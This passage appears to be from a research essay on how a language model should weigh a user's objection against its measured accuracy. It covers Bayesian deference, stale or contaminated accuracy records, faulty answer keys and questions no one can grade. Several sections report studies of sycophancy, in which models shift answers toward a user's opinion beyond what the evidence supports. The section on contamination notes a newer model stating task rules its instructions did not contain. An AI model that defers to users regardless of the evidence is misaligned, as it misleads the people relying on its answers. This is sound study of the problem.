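Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time after a correct suggestion and 30% of the time after a wrong one. An adviser who is right 80% of the time would then bring the model's accuracy to 82%. That is a gain of 42 points if the model scores 40% alone, but a loss of 8 points if it scores 90% alone. To help, the adviser would have to be right more than about 15% of the time in the first case and more than about 92% in the second.

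A rule based only on the adviser's reliability must treat both cases alike, so it makes the wrong choice in one of them. When the adviser was 80% accurate, the best such rule for all nine models was to always listen. Always listening lost up to 9.5 points of accuracy compared with a rule that also used the model's own chance of being right, while never listening lost 18 to 35 points. An accuracy record supplies the missing *G*, but more coarsely than this study, which estimated *G* for each problem from repeated attempts.

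The adviser's accuracy can also be a poor guide when the adviser and the model make similar mistakes. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time when someone suggested it, compared with 6% for similar wrong answers it hadn't produced. A second language model that is weak in the same subjects is therefore a riskier adviser than its accuracy score would indicate.

### Separating warranted from unwarranted updating

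These comparisons with Bayes' rule need either a known accuracy for the adviser or questions with known answers. The method that Atwell and colleagues call BASIL needs neither. It asks a model for several probabilities and tests whether they fit together:

1. Ask how likely some outcome is, such as two people reaching a deal.
2. Describe a piece of evidence, and ask how likely it would be if the outcome occurred and if it didn't.
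3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should believe after seeing the evidence.
4. Ask what it does believe after seeing the evidence, first with no one's opinion in the prompt, then with a named third party predicting the outcome, then with the user predicting it.

Suppose a model starts at 60% and judges the evidence twice as likely if the deal happens than if it doesn't, so it should end at 75%. If it reports 80% with no opinion, 83% with a third party's opinion and 90% with the user's, the difference between 83% and 90% measures the user's extra influence. The model's distance from the Bayesian answer also grows from 5 points with no opinion to 15 with the user's.

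Atwell and colleagues applied this to forecasts of conversations, moral judgments and judgments of what a culture finds acceptable. All the models shifted further toward an opinion when it came from the user than when it came from a third party. For GPT-4o-mini, most of the shift came from hearing any opinion at all, while for Llama-3.2-3B, all of it came from the opinion being the user's. Agreeing with the user generally increased Bayesian error when the model had already moved too far and reduced it when the model hadn't moved far enough, so averaging over both cases can make sycophancy look harmless.

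The method is less suitable for disputes in which the user may know something relevant. Its Bayesian answer counts the evidence but gives no weight to anyone's opinion, so a justified shift toward a knowledgeable user counts as an error. The comparison with a third party avoids this problem only if the model gives the third party's opinion the right weight, which is unlikely for a model that defers even to dogs. A developer with measured dispute rates could include them in the Bayesian calculation and count only shifts beyond the resulting answer as unwarranted.

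### Whether a correct figure is enough

A correct accuracy figure probably isn't enough if the model has to do the weighing itself. The most precise comparisons with Bayes' rule used small or old models, so a frontier model might use an accuracy figure well. But no experiment here shows this, and GPT-5.6 Terra still lost about 9 points of accuracy when the specialist in Tang and Lin's experiment disagreed without giving a reason.

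These tests told models how often an adviser is right, which indicates how strong the objection is. The proposal would tell a model how often it is right on such questions, which gives the odds that its answer was correct before anyone objected. If models discount those odds whenever someone disagrees, they may discount the record too. With a weight of 0.4, odds of 4 to 1 from an 80% record would count as only about 1.7 to 1. Models may instead treat a developer's statement about their accuracy as new evidence and give it too much weight. Ding and colleagues' corrected estimates did improve a model's decisions about when to search, but no user was objecting.

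Researchers could easily run the missing experiment. They could give a model several different figures for its accuracy, have a user dispute its answers, and compare how far the model shifts with the shift Bayes' rule implies, separately for right and wrong answers. They should include false figures as well as true ones, because a model that holds firm whatever figure it is given isn't using that figure.

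Until someone runs that test, the separate controller described earlier is the safer choice because it gives the model an action instead of a percentage. The models Guo and colleagues tested responded sensibly when told "the answer is not (X)" but badly when given a percentage that implied the same thing. Lee found that plain instructions can also fail, so the controller should run any search itself rather than tell the model to.

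## How a record becomes wrong

A controller can weigh all the evidence correctly and still mishandle a dispute if the accuracy record is wrong. A record that overstates the model's accuracy leads it to defend wrong answers when users dispute them, while one that understates it leads the model to withdraw right answers or check them unnecessarily.

### A new version of the model

An accuracy record describes one version of a model, and some developers now replace versions every few weeks. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It replaced Gemini 4 Argon in the Gemini app, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*.

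An update can also change a model's accuracy in one domain differently from the rest. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot claimed "consistent gains in every domain" on the Kimi blog, but it had also removed cyberattack material from the training data to make the downloadable model harder to misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%.

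The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate in that domain, from 9.5% to 19%. A record from the uncut version would make the released model too confident about software flaws, and K3's record would make it far too cautious. These failure rates come from tasks rather than questions, but K3.1 Pro's factual accuracy changed too. On another of Moonshot's tests, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% to 8.3%.

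A newer version of a model isn't necessarily better at every task. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared how well three successive Llama models reproduced patterns in people's survey answers. The two older models each matched the sign of the human result in 13 of 14 test pairs, while the newest matched it in only 10. Fourteen pairs is a very small test, but the result is enough to show that developers shouldn't assume a new version is better without measuring it.

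Retesting every domain in full after each release would be expensive. A developer can instead keep the old record at a reduced weight and add a small new test. Suppose the old version got 800 out of 1,000 questions right in some domain, and the new version gets 45 out of 50. Simply adding the counts gives 845 out of 1,050, or 80%, which nearly ignores the new result. If the developer reduces the old record to the weight of 50 questions, it counts as 40 right out of 50, and the estimate is

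(40 + 45)/(50 + 50) = 0.85.

The right weight depends on how much accuracy typically changes between versions. By the same Bayesian reasoning as for borrowing from a broad class, it is about *p*(1 − *p*)/*s*² − 1, where *p* is the old accuracy and *s* is the typical change:

| Typical change between versions | Weight of the old record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 399 questions | 0.81 |
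| 5.6 points | 50 questions | 0.85 |
| 12 points | 10 questions | 0.88 |

A developer can estimate *s* from earlier updates, separately for each domain if there is enough data. When accuracy has jumped by 48 points, as it did on Moonshot's test of software flaws, the old record deserves almost no weight.

Even an up-to-date average can hide gains and losses on individual questions. A model that goes from 80 right answers to 85 on the same 100 questions may have gained five and lost none, or gained fifteen and lost ten. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) proposes testing confidence on the questions that one version gets right and another gets wrong. An estimate based only on topic or difficulty is the same for both versions, so it can't match both results. If the test includes both versions' answers to every such question, that estimate has an AUROC of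 exactly 0.5. A new accuracy record corrects the domain average, but only evidence from the current version can show which answers have changed.

All of this assumes someone knows the model has changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that replacing the underlying model without notice invalidates the record, even when the public name stays the same. A hospital that uses a model through another company's service should therefore ask for a version that will not change, or regularly repeat a short test.

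### The same weights, run differently

A record can also go out of date even if nobody has retrained the model. Quantization saves memory by storing each of a model's weights in fewer bits. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave the same 3,000 trivia questions to compressed and 16-bit versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The study used AUROC and the M-ratio to measure how informative the model's confidence was in each domain. The M-ratio divides a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by a measure of how well the model does the task. A ratio of 1 is supposed to mean that the model's confidence is as informative as its performance allows.

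| Domain | M-ratio, compressed | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, compressed | AUROC, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.619 | 0.643 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.710 | 0.680 |

Arts went from the worst domain to the best by M-ratio. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the formats, but the ranks in the table give −0.2. The order of the domains by AUROC was the same in both formats. This only slightly favors AUROC, because four domains would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24, and three of the 16-bit scores are within about a point of one another.

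Cacioli had originally set out to repair a weak domain by training the model on it. In an earlier diagnosis, made in the compressed format, science had the lowest M-ratio, 0.79. Cacioli fine-tuned the model on 651 science examples designed to raise its confidence in right answers. For comparison, Cacioli gave other copies the same amount of training on all four domains or on geography alone. Cacioli registered four predictions in advance: the science training would improve the model's monitoring in science, leave the other domains unharmed, and beat each of the two alternatives.

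The results supported none of the four. The science training doubled the gap between the model's average confidence in right and wrong science answers, but the confidence scores for the two groups still overlapped so much that they separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. The effect wasn't specific to the trained subject either, since training on geography widened the gap more in science than in geography. The margins of error were wide, so a useful effect remains possible.

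The diagnosis came from the compressed model and the test used the 16-bit one, and Cacioli blames this change of format. That can't be the whole explanation, because the table shows science with the highest M-ratio in the compressed format too. A new set of questions was enough to overturn the diagnosis without any change of format.

In July 2026 Cacioli dropped the M-ratio from the study that had identified science as the weak domain. The M-ratio requires a choice between two alternatives, which open-ended questions don't offer, so differences in it mostly reflect the spread of the confidence scores. The finding about science held up on corrected labels and with a better measure, but the M-ratio that first led Cacioli to it was not valid evidence. A developer who plans to retrain a model on its weakest domain should first confirm the weakness on new questions and with a second measure.

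In the same revised study, raising the randomness of the models' answers lowered accuracy in all four models but hardly changed how informative confidence was in three of them. The wording of a request for confidence can also change the confidence a model reports. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence in equivalent ways. For between 4% and 9% of answers, the reported confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8, so a model that used that threshold to decide whether to hold an answer would have changed its decision.

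The quantization study doesn't compare accuracy between the two formats, so it isn't evidence that compressing a model makes a plain accuracy record wrong. Compression is a greater risk to anything fitted to the model's confidence, such as a correction curve or a likelihood ratio. The developer should run the tests with the same format, randomness and prompts that users get, and store those settings with the record. Anyone who downloads an open model and compresses it further needs to check the developer's figures on their own copy.

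### Leaked test questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It makes the record too high, because the model can remember answers to the test that it couldn't have worked out. Let *s* be the measured score, *ℓ* the share of questions that leaked, and *a* the accuracy on fresh questions. If the model always gets leaked questions right, then *s* = *ℓ* + (1 − *ℓ*)*a*, so

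*a* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/(1 − *ℓ*).

With a score of 90% and 30% of the questions leaked, accuracy on fresh questions is 0.6/0.7, or about 86%.

A record that is four points too high can change the model's response. At the dispute rates that Huang found for chatbot users after an endorsement, a disputed answer has an 84% chance of being right with a record of 90%, but only 78% with a record of 86%. The model in the earlier example should hold a disputed release date when its chance of being right is above 80%, so the inflated record would make it defend a date that it should check.

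Leaks are especially harmful to a record by subject because they affect some subjects more than others. For *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for nine MMLU questions from each of the 57 subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if the results contained the right answer and enough of the question's wording. The overall rate was 13.8%, and across broad subject groups it ranged from 10.3% in the humanities to 18.1% in science and mathematics. Philosophy had the highest rate, with six of nine questions contaminated, followed by anatomy with five. With only nine questions per subject, each one changes the subject's rate by about 11 percentage points, and finding a question on the web doesn't prove that a model trained on it.

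Reddy and Karmakar also reworded 100 questions from six subjects to describe things indirectly instead of naming them. Across six models, accuracy fell by about 20 points in law and ethics, 5 in mathematics and 2 in history. They take this to confirm that the models had memorized the more contaminated subjects. But the drops match contamination only loosely, since neither the law subject nor the ethics subject they reworded is among the 15 most contaminated on their list. Indirect wording may also just make some questions harder. Their tables also give different average accuracies on the original questions, 61.5% in one and 66.0% in another.

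Anatomy also stands out in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025). Removing the questions that had probably leaked cut the small model Qwen-7B's accuracy on that subject by 35.4%. But leak detection can fail. The study's method flagged more questions in moral scenarios than in any other subject, probably because those questions all reuse the same answer options.

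The most direct evidence comes from Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They tested four base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test. Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the options and the correct answer.

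| Test | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 34.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU) | 6.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

A correction for one model or subject can't be used for another. Qin and colleagues propose an "Anti-Hack" score that counts every leaked question as wrong, which moves ERNIE from first to last of the four models they tested. That score is useful for penalizing leaks but badly underestimates accuracy. In the example where 30% of the questions leaked, it would give 60% instead of 86%.

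The formula also assumes that models always get leaked questions right, and its estimate can be far too low when they don't. On GSM8K, ERNIE scored 91.2%, so the formula puts its accuracy on fresh questions at 56%. But the published scores imply that it got about 92% of the leaked questions right and 86% of the others. The 86% may still be too high, because the test for leaks can miss some. If a developer can identify the leaked questions, dropping them and using the score on the rest is better than applying the formula.

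Contamination can also make a new version look better than it is. Qin and colleagues had Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro attempt 63 computing tasks with hidden grading rules. K3.1 Pro stated rules that its instructions didn't contain on nine of the tasks, while K3 did so on one. On a different set of 89 programming tasks, K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the tasks were changed slightly. The changed tasks may have been harder, but a developer who saw only the 83.8% score would expect too much of the model on unfamiliar work.

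The most reliable remedy is to write new questions for each domain, keep them private, and replace them regularly.

### Wrong answer keys

One drawback of new questions is that few people have checked their answers. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. At first they thought GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had written the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each of these cases. Its final score with web access was 49 out of 50.

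After the runs, an automated review also found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one answer was defensible. The researchers changed the answer key to accept the conventions the models had used.

Faulty keys distort the records of strong models most. If a share *q* of the answers in the key are wrong, and the model never happens to give the same wrong answer, its measured accuracy is *a*(1 − *q*). With 8% of the key wrong:

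| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of apparent errors that are really right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 7% |
| 80% | 74% | 24% |
| 98% | 90% | 80% |

In the last row, most of the model's apparent mistakes are errors in the answer key. At the dispute rates used above, a disputed answer has a 97% chance of being right if the model's record is 98%, but an 84% chance if its record is 90%. If the stakes were as high as in the court citation, where the model should hold its answer when that chance is above 95%, the faulty key would make it check an answer it had good reason to keep.

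Errors in the answer key also distort corrections to the model's confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* notes that one TriviaQA key credits the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles. He won eight, so a model that confidently gives the correct number looks overconfident. Automatic markers make mistakes too. In the same study, a model checked claims about people's lives against Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts.

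Researchers usually look for marking errors by rechecking the answers marked wrong. This can only raise the score, because wrong answers that match a wrong key stay marked right. A model that has memorized a leaked test could produce many such answers. The checker should therefore also review a random sample of the answers marked right, ideally without knowing how they were marked.

### Refreshing the record from live use

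Users' own questions are the best match for future disputes, and they arrive continually. But users' reactions can't replace a marker. Suppose again that users dispute 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and consider 1,000 answers in each of two domains:

| True accuracy | Answers disputed | Accuracy on disputed answers | Accuracy if every undisputed answer counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
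| 90% | 140 | 64% | 86% |
| 50% | 300 | 17% | 70% |

Counting silence as approval shrinks the difference between the domains from 40 points to 16, so the model would be much too firm in its weak domain. Marking only the disputed answers is just as misleading, even if an expert marks them all correctly.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people regularly review a sample containing ordinary cases as well as flagged and borderline ones. The developer can then weight each group by its share of all answers. In the 90% domain, suppose an expert marks 70 of the 140 disputed answers and finds 45 right, then marks 86 of the 860 undisputed ones and finds 81 right. The estimate is

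0.14 × 45/70 + 0.86 × 81/86 = 0.90.

These 156 marked answers also show how often users dispute right and wrong answers, which the controller needs to weigh an objection. The expert should choose answers at random within each group, since the easiest ones to verify are probably not typical.

The controller can bias the new data. If it makes the model search before answering questions about case law, the answers that users see will be more accurate than the model's unaided ones. A developer who put those results into the record would conclude that the model had improved and stop the searches, and the old error rate would return. To prevent this, the system should save the answer the model gives before any search and have the expert mark both that answer and the final one.

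## Questions for which no record can be measured

Private test questions, corrected answer keys and regular samples all depend on someone who can mark an answer right or wrong. For some questions nobody can, at least not yet. Suppose a user asks a model these four questions and replies "That is wrong" to every answer:

| Question | Why nobody can mark the answer |
|---|---|
| Will this bill pass by next June? | The outcome arrives late |
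| Which of these two research proposals is better? | Only experts can judge, and they have only their opinions to go on |
| Will this drug suppress a certain gene in these cancer cells? | The area is new and has no marked cases yet |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | The experts disagree |

### Answers that arrive late

A forecast can be scored once its outcome is known. The forecasting website Metaculus runs major models on most of its open questions and scores them as the questions resolve (*FutureEval*). One outcome reveals little about a model's accuracy, because well-calibrated 70% forecasts still fail three times in ten. To estimate how often a model's 70% forecasts come true, a developer needs about 100 resolved ones for a margin of error of 9 percentage points at 95% confidence, and about 320 for a margin of 5.

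A high hit rate isn't enough either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even 100% would be unimpressive on questions like whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so the only useful comparison is between forecasters. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won:

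| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a similar conclusion from a different set of questions. So if the bot team forecasts 70% and the professionals forecast 40%, neither group's record justifies ignoring the other, and something near 55% is reasonable. A single chatbot's forecast deserves less weight than the team's. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

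The table also shows that a record can be out of date by the time outcomes are known. A record from the second quarter of 2025 would have made the bots of spring 2026 far too ready to yield. If a question takes a year to resolve, the developer has probably replaced the model that answered it. Testing the new model on old questions doesn't fix this, because its training data or a web search may contain the outcomes. Questions that resolve within weeks give a more current record, but skill at those may not carry over to a question about the next ten years.

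Forecasts need separate records by subject too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Answers only experts can judge

No later event will show which of two research proposals was better, since usually nobody carries out both. A developer can instead ask experts and count how often the model agrees with them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* for AI safety proposals, all written by a Claude model. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

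At first the researchers agreed 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

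With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The average also hides a large difference. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it matched only about a quarter when they answered the same one. Models seem to have favored whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although their instructions told them not to. (A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal before the discussions.)

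If the 60% served as an accuracy record, it would tell the model to yield to a researcher. Suppose the model matches the labels 60% of the time, a researcher matches them 77% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the model's choice matches the label with probability

(0.6 × 0.23)/(0.6 × 0.23 + 0.4 × 0.77) ≈ 0.31.

But this is the chance of agreeing with a panel, not of being right. If any two experts made mistakes independently and equally often, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time, and a model that matched 60% of their labels would be right about 64% of the time. Experts who trained in the same field probably share some mistakes, in which case their agreement doesn't show how often they are right. Baig and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement in the discussions. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, which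 discussion can fix. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A panel's majority view on those points depends partly on who was on the panel.

A model can also learn to match the panel without learning to judge proposals. When Baig and colleagues put examples of the researchers' preferences in the prompt, models often tried to identify which techniques particular researchers liked.

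Other substitutes judge research by what happens afterwards instead of using panels. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, which measures how much other researchers used them. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's proposals by how closely they match what researchers published the following year. This score measures how well the model anticipates its field, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count against the model.

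Models look much better where an experiment can produce a score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a fixed coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing. That model wasn't in the August *TASTE* results, and improving an experiment with feedback is a different skill from judging a written plan. Still, a developer who relied on a model's record in experiments to make it defend its opinions of safety proposals would be taking a large risk.

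### New areas with no marked cases

In a new area, answers can be graded, but hardly anyone has graded them yet. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, show how much depends on this grading. They built 96,000 biological hypotheses from published data on the effects of drugs on gene activity, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genes and human traits. For each hypothesis, they give a model up to 16 related experimental results and ask for the probability that the hypothesis is true.

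Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But the probabilities they gave were too low, so their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Telling models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their ranking worse. Fitting a curve to marked answers corrected most of the calibration error, but this can't be done in a new area because it has no marked answers.

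Igoe and colleagues also trained a classifier on two of the areas and tested it on the third. It kept 70% of the fully trained version's performance on drug effects, but only 26% on links between genes and traits. Its calibration carried over to the new area, but it lost most of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

Even the favorable calibration result may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers made exactly half the hypotheses true in every area. If the evidence for a hypothesis multiplies its odds by four, the hypothesis has an 80% chance of being true where half of all hypotheses are true, but a 31% chance where only one in ten is. A correction learned in the first setting would leave the model far too confident in the second.

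A developer therefore needs at least a small set of outcomes that are typical of the new area. The first experiments scientists run there may not be typical. Igoe and colleagues' trained model was good at picking the experiments that would change its beliefs most. That is a sensible way to do science, but it gives a biased sample for measuring accuracy, so some experiments should be chosen at random.

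### Questions on which experts disagree

Kelly remarks that track records are harder to obtain in some fields than in others. Morality and politics are among the hardest, because the people who would grade the answers also disagree about them. Some political disputes contain questions that data could settle, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduced employment in a particular state. A model can have a record on those questions, but not on whether the higher pay justified any job losses.

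Elga gives a deeper reason why such records are hard to get. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends from opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. On the Equal Weight View, Ann should set aside her reasoning about abortion and ask how likely Beth is to be right if they disagree. But they have already discussed related questions, such as whether human beings have souls and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of them, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too.

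Ann could set aside those questions too. But they are connected to so many others that, once she has set them all aside, Elga thinks there may be no definite fact about what she still thinks of Beth. Ann and Beth have nothing comparable to the calculator that both friends with the restaurant bill trusted, and Elga concludes that the Equal Weight View doesn't require Ann to give up her opinion.

This conclusion is a little too convenient, since Beth can dismiss Ann in the same way. The problem is worse for a language model because its opinions on souls, rights and abortion all come from the same training, so a slant in one is likely to appear in the others. If it judged users' reliability by how much they agreed with its other opinions, nearly everyone who disputed an answer would look unreliable.

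Deferring to moral experts would avoid the lack of a measurable record if anyone could identify those experts. Peter Singer argues that they exist, because people who reason carefully, know the facts and have time to think should reach sounder moral conclusions than people who don't. Michael Cholbi replies that someone who needs a moral expert's help cannot tell who the experts are, which he calls the credentials problem. Sarah McGrath contrasts moral experts with weather forecasters, whose predictions anyone can compare with the weather.

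Defenders of moral expertise can point to indirect signs of it, such as consistency, impartiality and good judgment in cases where nearly everyone agrees. These signs rule out some people as experts. But people on both sides of the abortion debate agree that slavery was wrong, so both sides would do equally well on a test made of easy cases, and the results would not help settle the dispute.

### Other substitutes for a marked answer

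*Consistency checks* compare a model's answers with one another. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing, these add up to 120%, so at least one is wrong by 10 points or more. This error can be detected before the vote. In *TASTE*, swapping the order of two proposals moved models' stated preferences by up to 25 points, and the models whose preferences moved most tended to agree least with the researchers.

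These checks measure coherence, so they can show that a model is unreliable but not that it is accurate. A model that said 99% and 1% about the bill would satisfy them, however unlikely the bill was. An answer that a model repeats every time would also satisfy them, but it may be a firmly learned mistake, as Yax and colleagues found.

*Peer prediction* scores a judge by how well their answers match those of other judges, with a correction for lazy agreement. In a version by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh, the score is

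agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions.

The method rewards effort without an answer key. Two judges who call every proposal good always agree, whether their verdicts are on the same proposal or on different ones, so they score zero. Now suppose half the proposals are good, and two careful judges are each right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of proposals and would agree 50% of the time if their verdicts on different proposals were compared, so they score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

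But suppose two other judges call the longer half of the proposals good. They always agree on the same proposal and agree half the time on different ones, so they score 0.5, the highest score possible. Peer prediction measures whether judges are responding to something in common, which need not be quality. Language models trained on much the same text have a great deal in common, so peer prediction is particularly unsuited to a panel of models.

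*Extension* applies a model's record on questions that can be marked to similar questions that can't, so its reliability depends on how similar they are. Igoe and colleagues could test this because they had the answers in all three areas, and they found that ranking ability mostly did not carry over from one area to another. A developer can run the same test by hiding the marks in one area, predicting the model's accuracy there from the other areas, and comparing the prediction with the marks. If the prediction fails where the answers are known, there is little reason to trust it where they aren't. Passing is weaker evidence, because whatever makes a question impossible to mark may also make it different from the rest.

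### What to do without a record

A model could *suspend judgment*, which claims the least. On Igoe and colleagues' hypotheses, a model that always said 50% would have scored as well as the frontier models did, but it couldn't have ranked the hypotheses as they could. A better reply about the cancer drug would be that this gene is a likelier target than another, without a precise percentage that nothing supports. An answer of 50% can also be a bold forecast, for example about a kind of bill that rarely passes. And a model that suspended judgment on everything a user disputed couldn't tell a user who defended slavery that it was wrong.

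The model could instead *report the range of views*. A claim that experts disagree can be checked even when their opinions can't. For example, a survey can be used to check the model's account of what moral philosophers think about eating meat, so the model can have an accuracy record on such reports. However, someone still has to decide whose views belong in the range, which brings back the problem of identifying experts. The method can also make a settled question look open if a few loud dissenters are enough to get a view included. Knowing that researchers are divided is also little help to a funder who must choose between two proposals today.

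The last option is to *rely on arguments alone*. The model gives its reasons, considers the user's, and changes its answer only if the user's reasons are better. This is close to how people usually argue about ethics, and nobody has to rank the parties by reliability first. Pushback that contains no argument doesn't change the answer. But the model has to judge the arguments with the same ability that nobody has been able to test. It may accept a bad argument, as GPT-4o-mini did when Tang and Lin's specialist gave one, or reject a good one with a fluent reply.

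For contested questions, the best default is probably to describe the main positions accurately and give the strongest argument for each. The model can then hold firm on the facts and on what each side believes, while leaving the moral conclusion to the user. Forecasts need a different default, because the user asked for a probability and will eventually see the result. The model should keep its number when the user says only "That is wrong", but change it when the user offers relevant new evidence, such as the resignation that morning of a bill's sponsor. With research proposals, a model that agrees with experts barely more often than chance should offer its preference as a suggestion and ask the researcher what it has missed.
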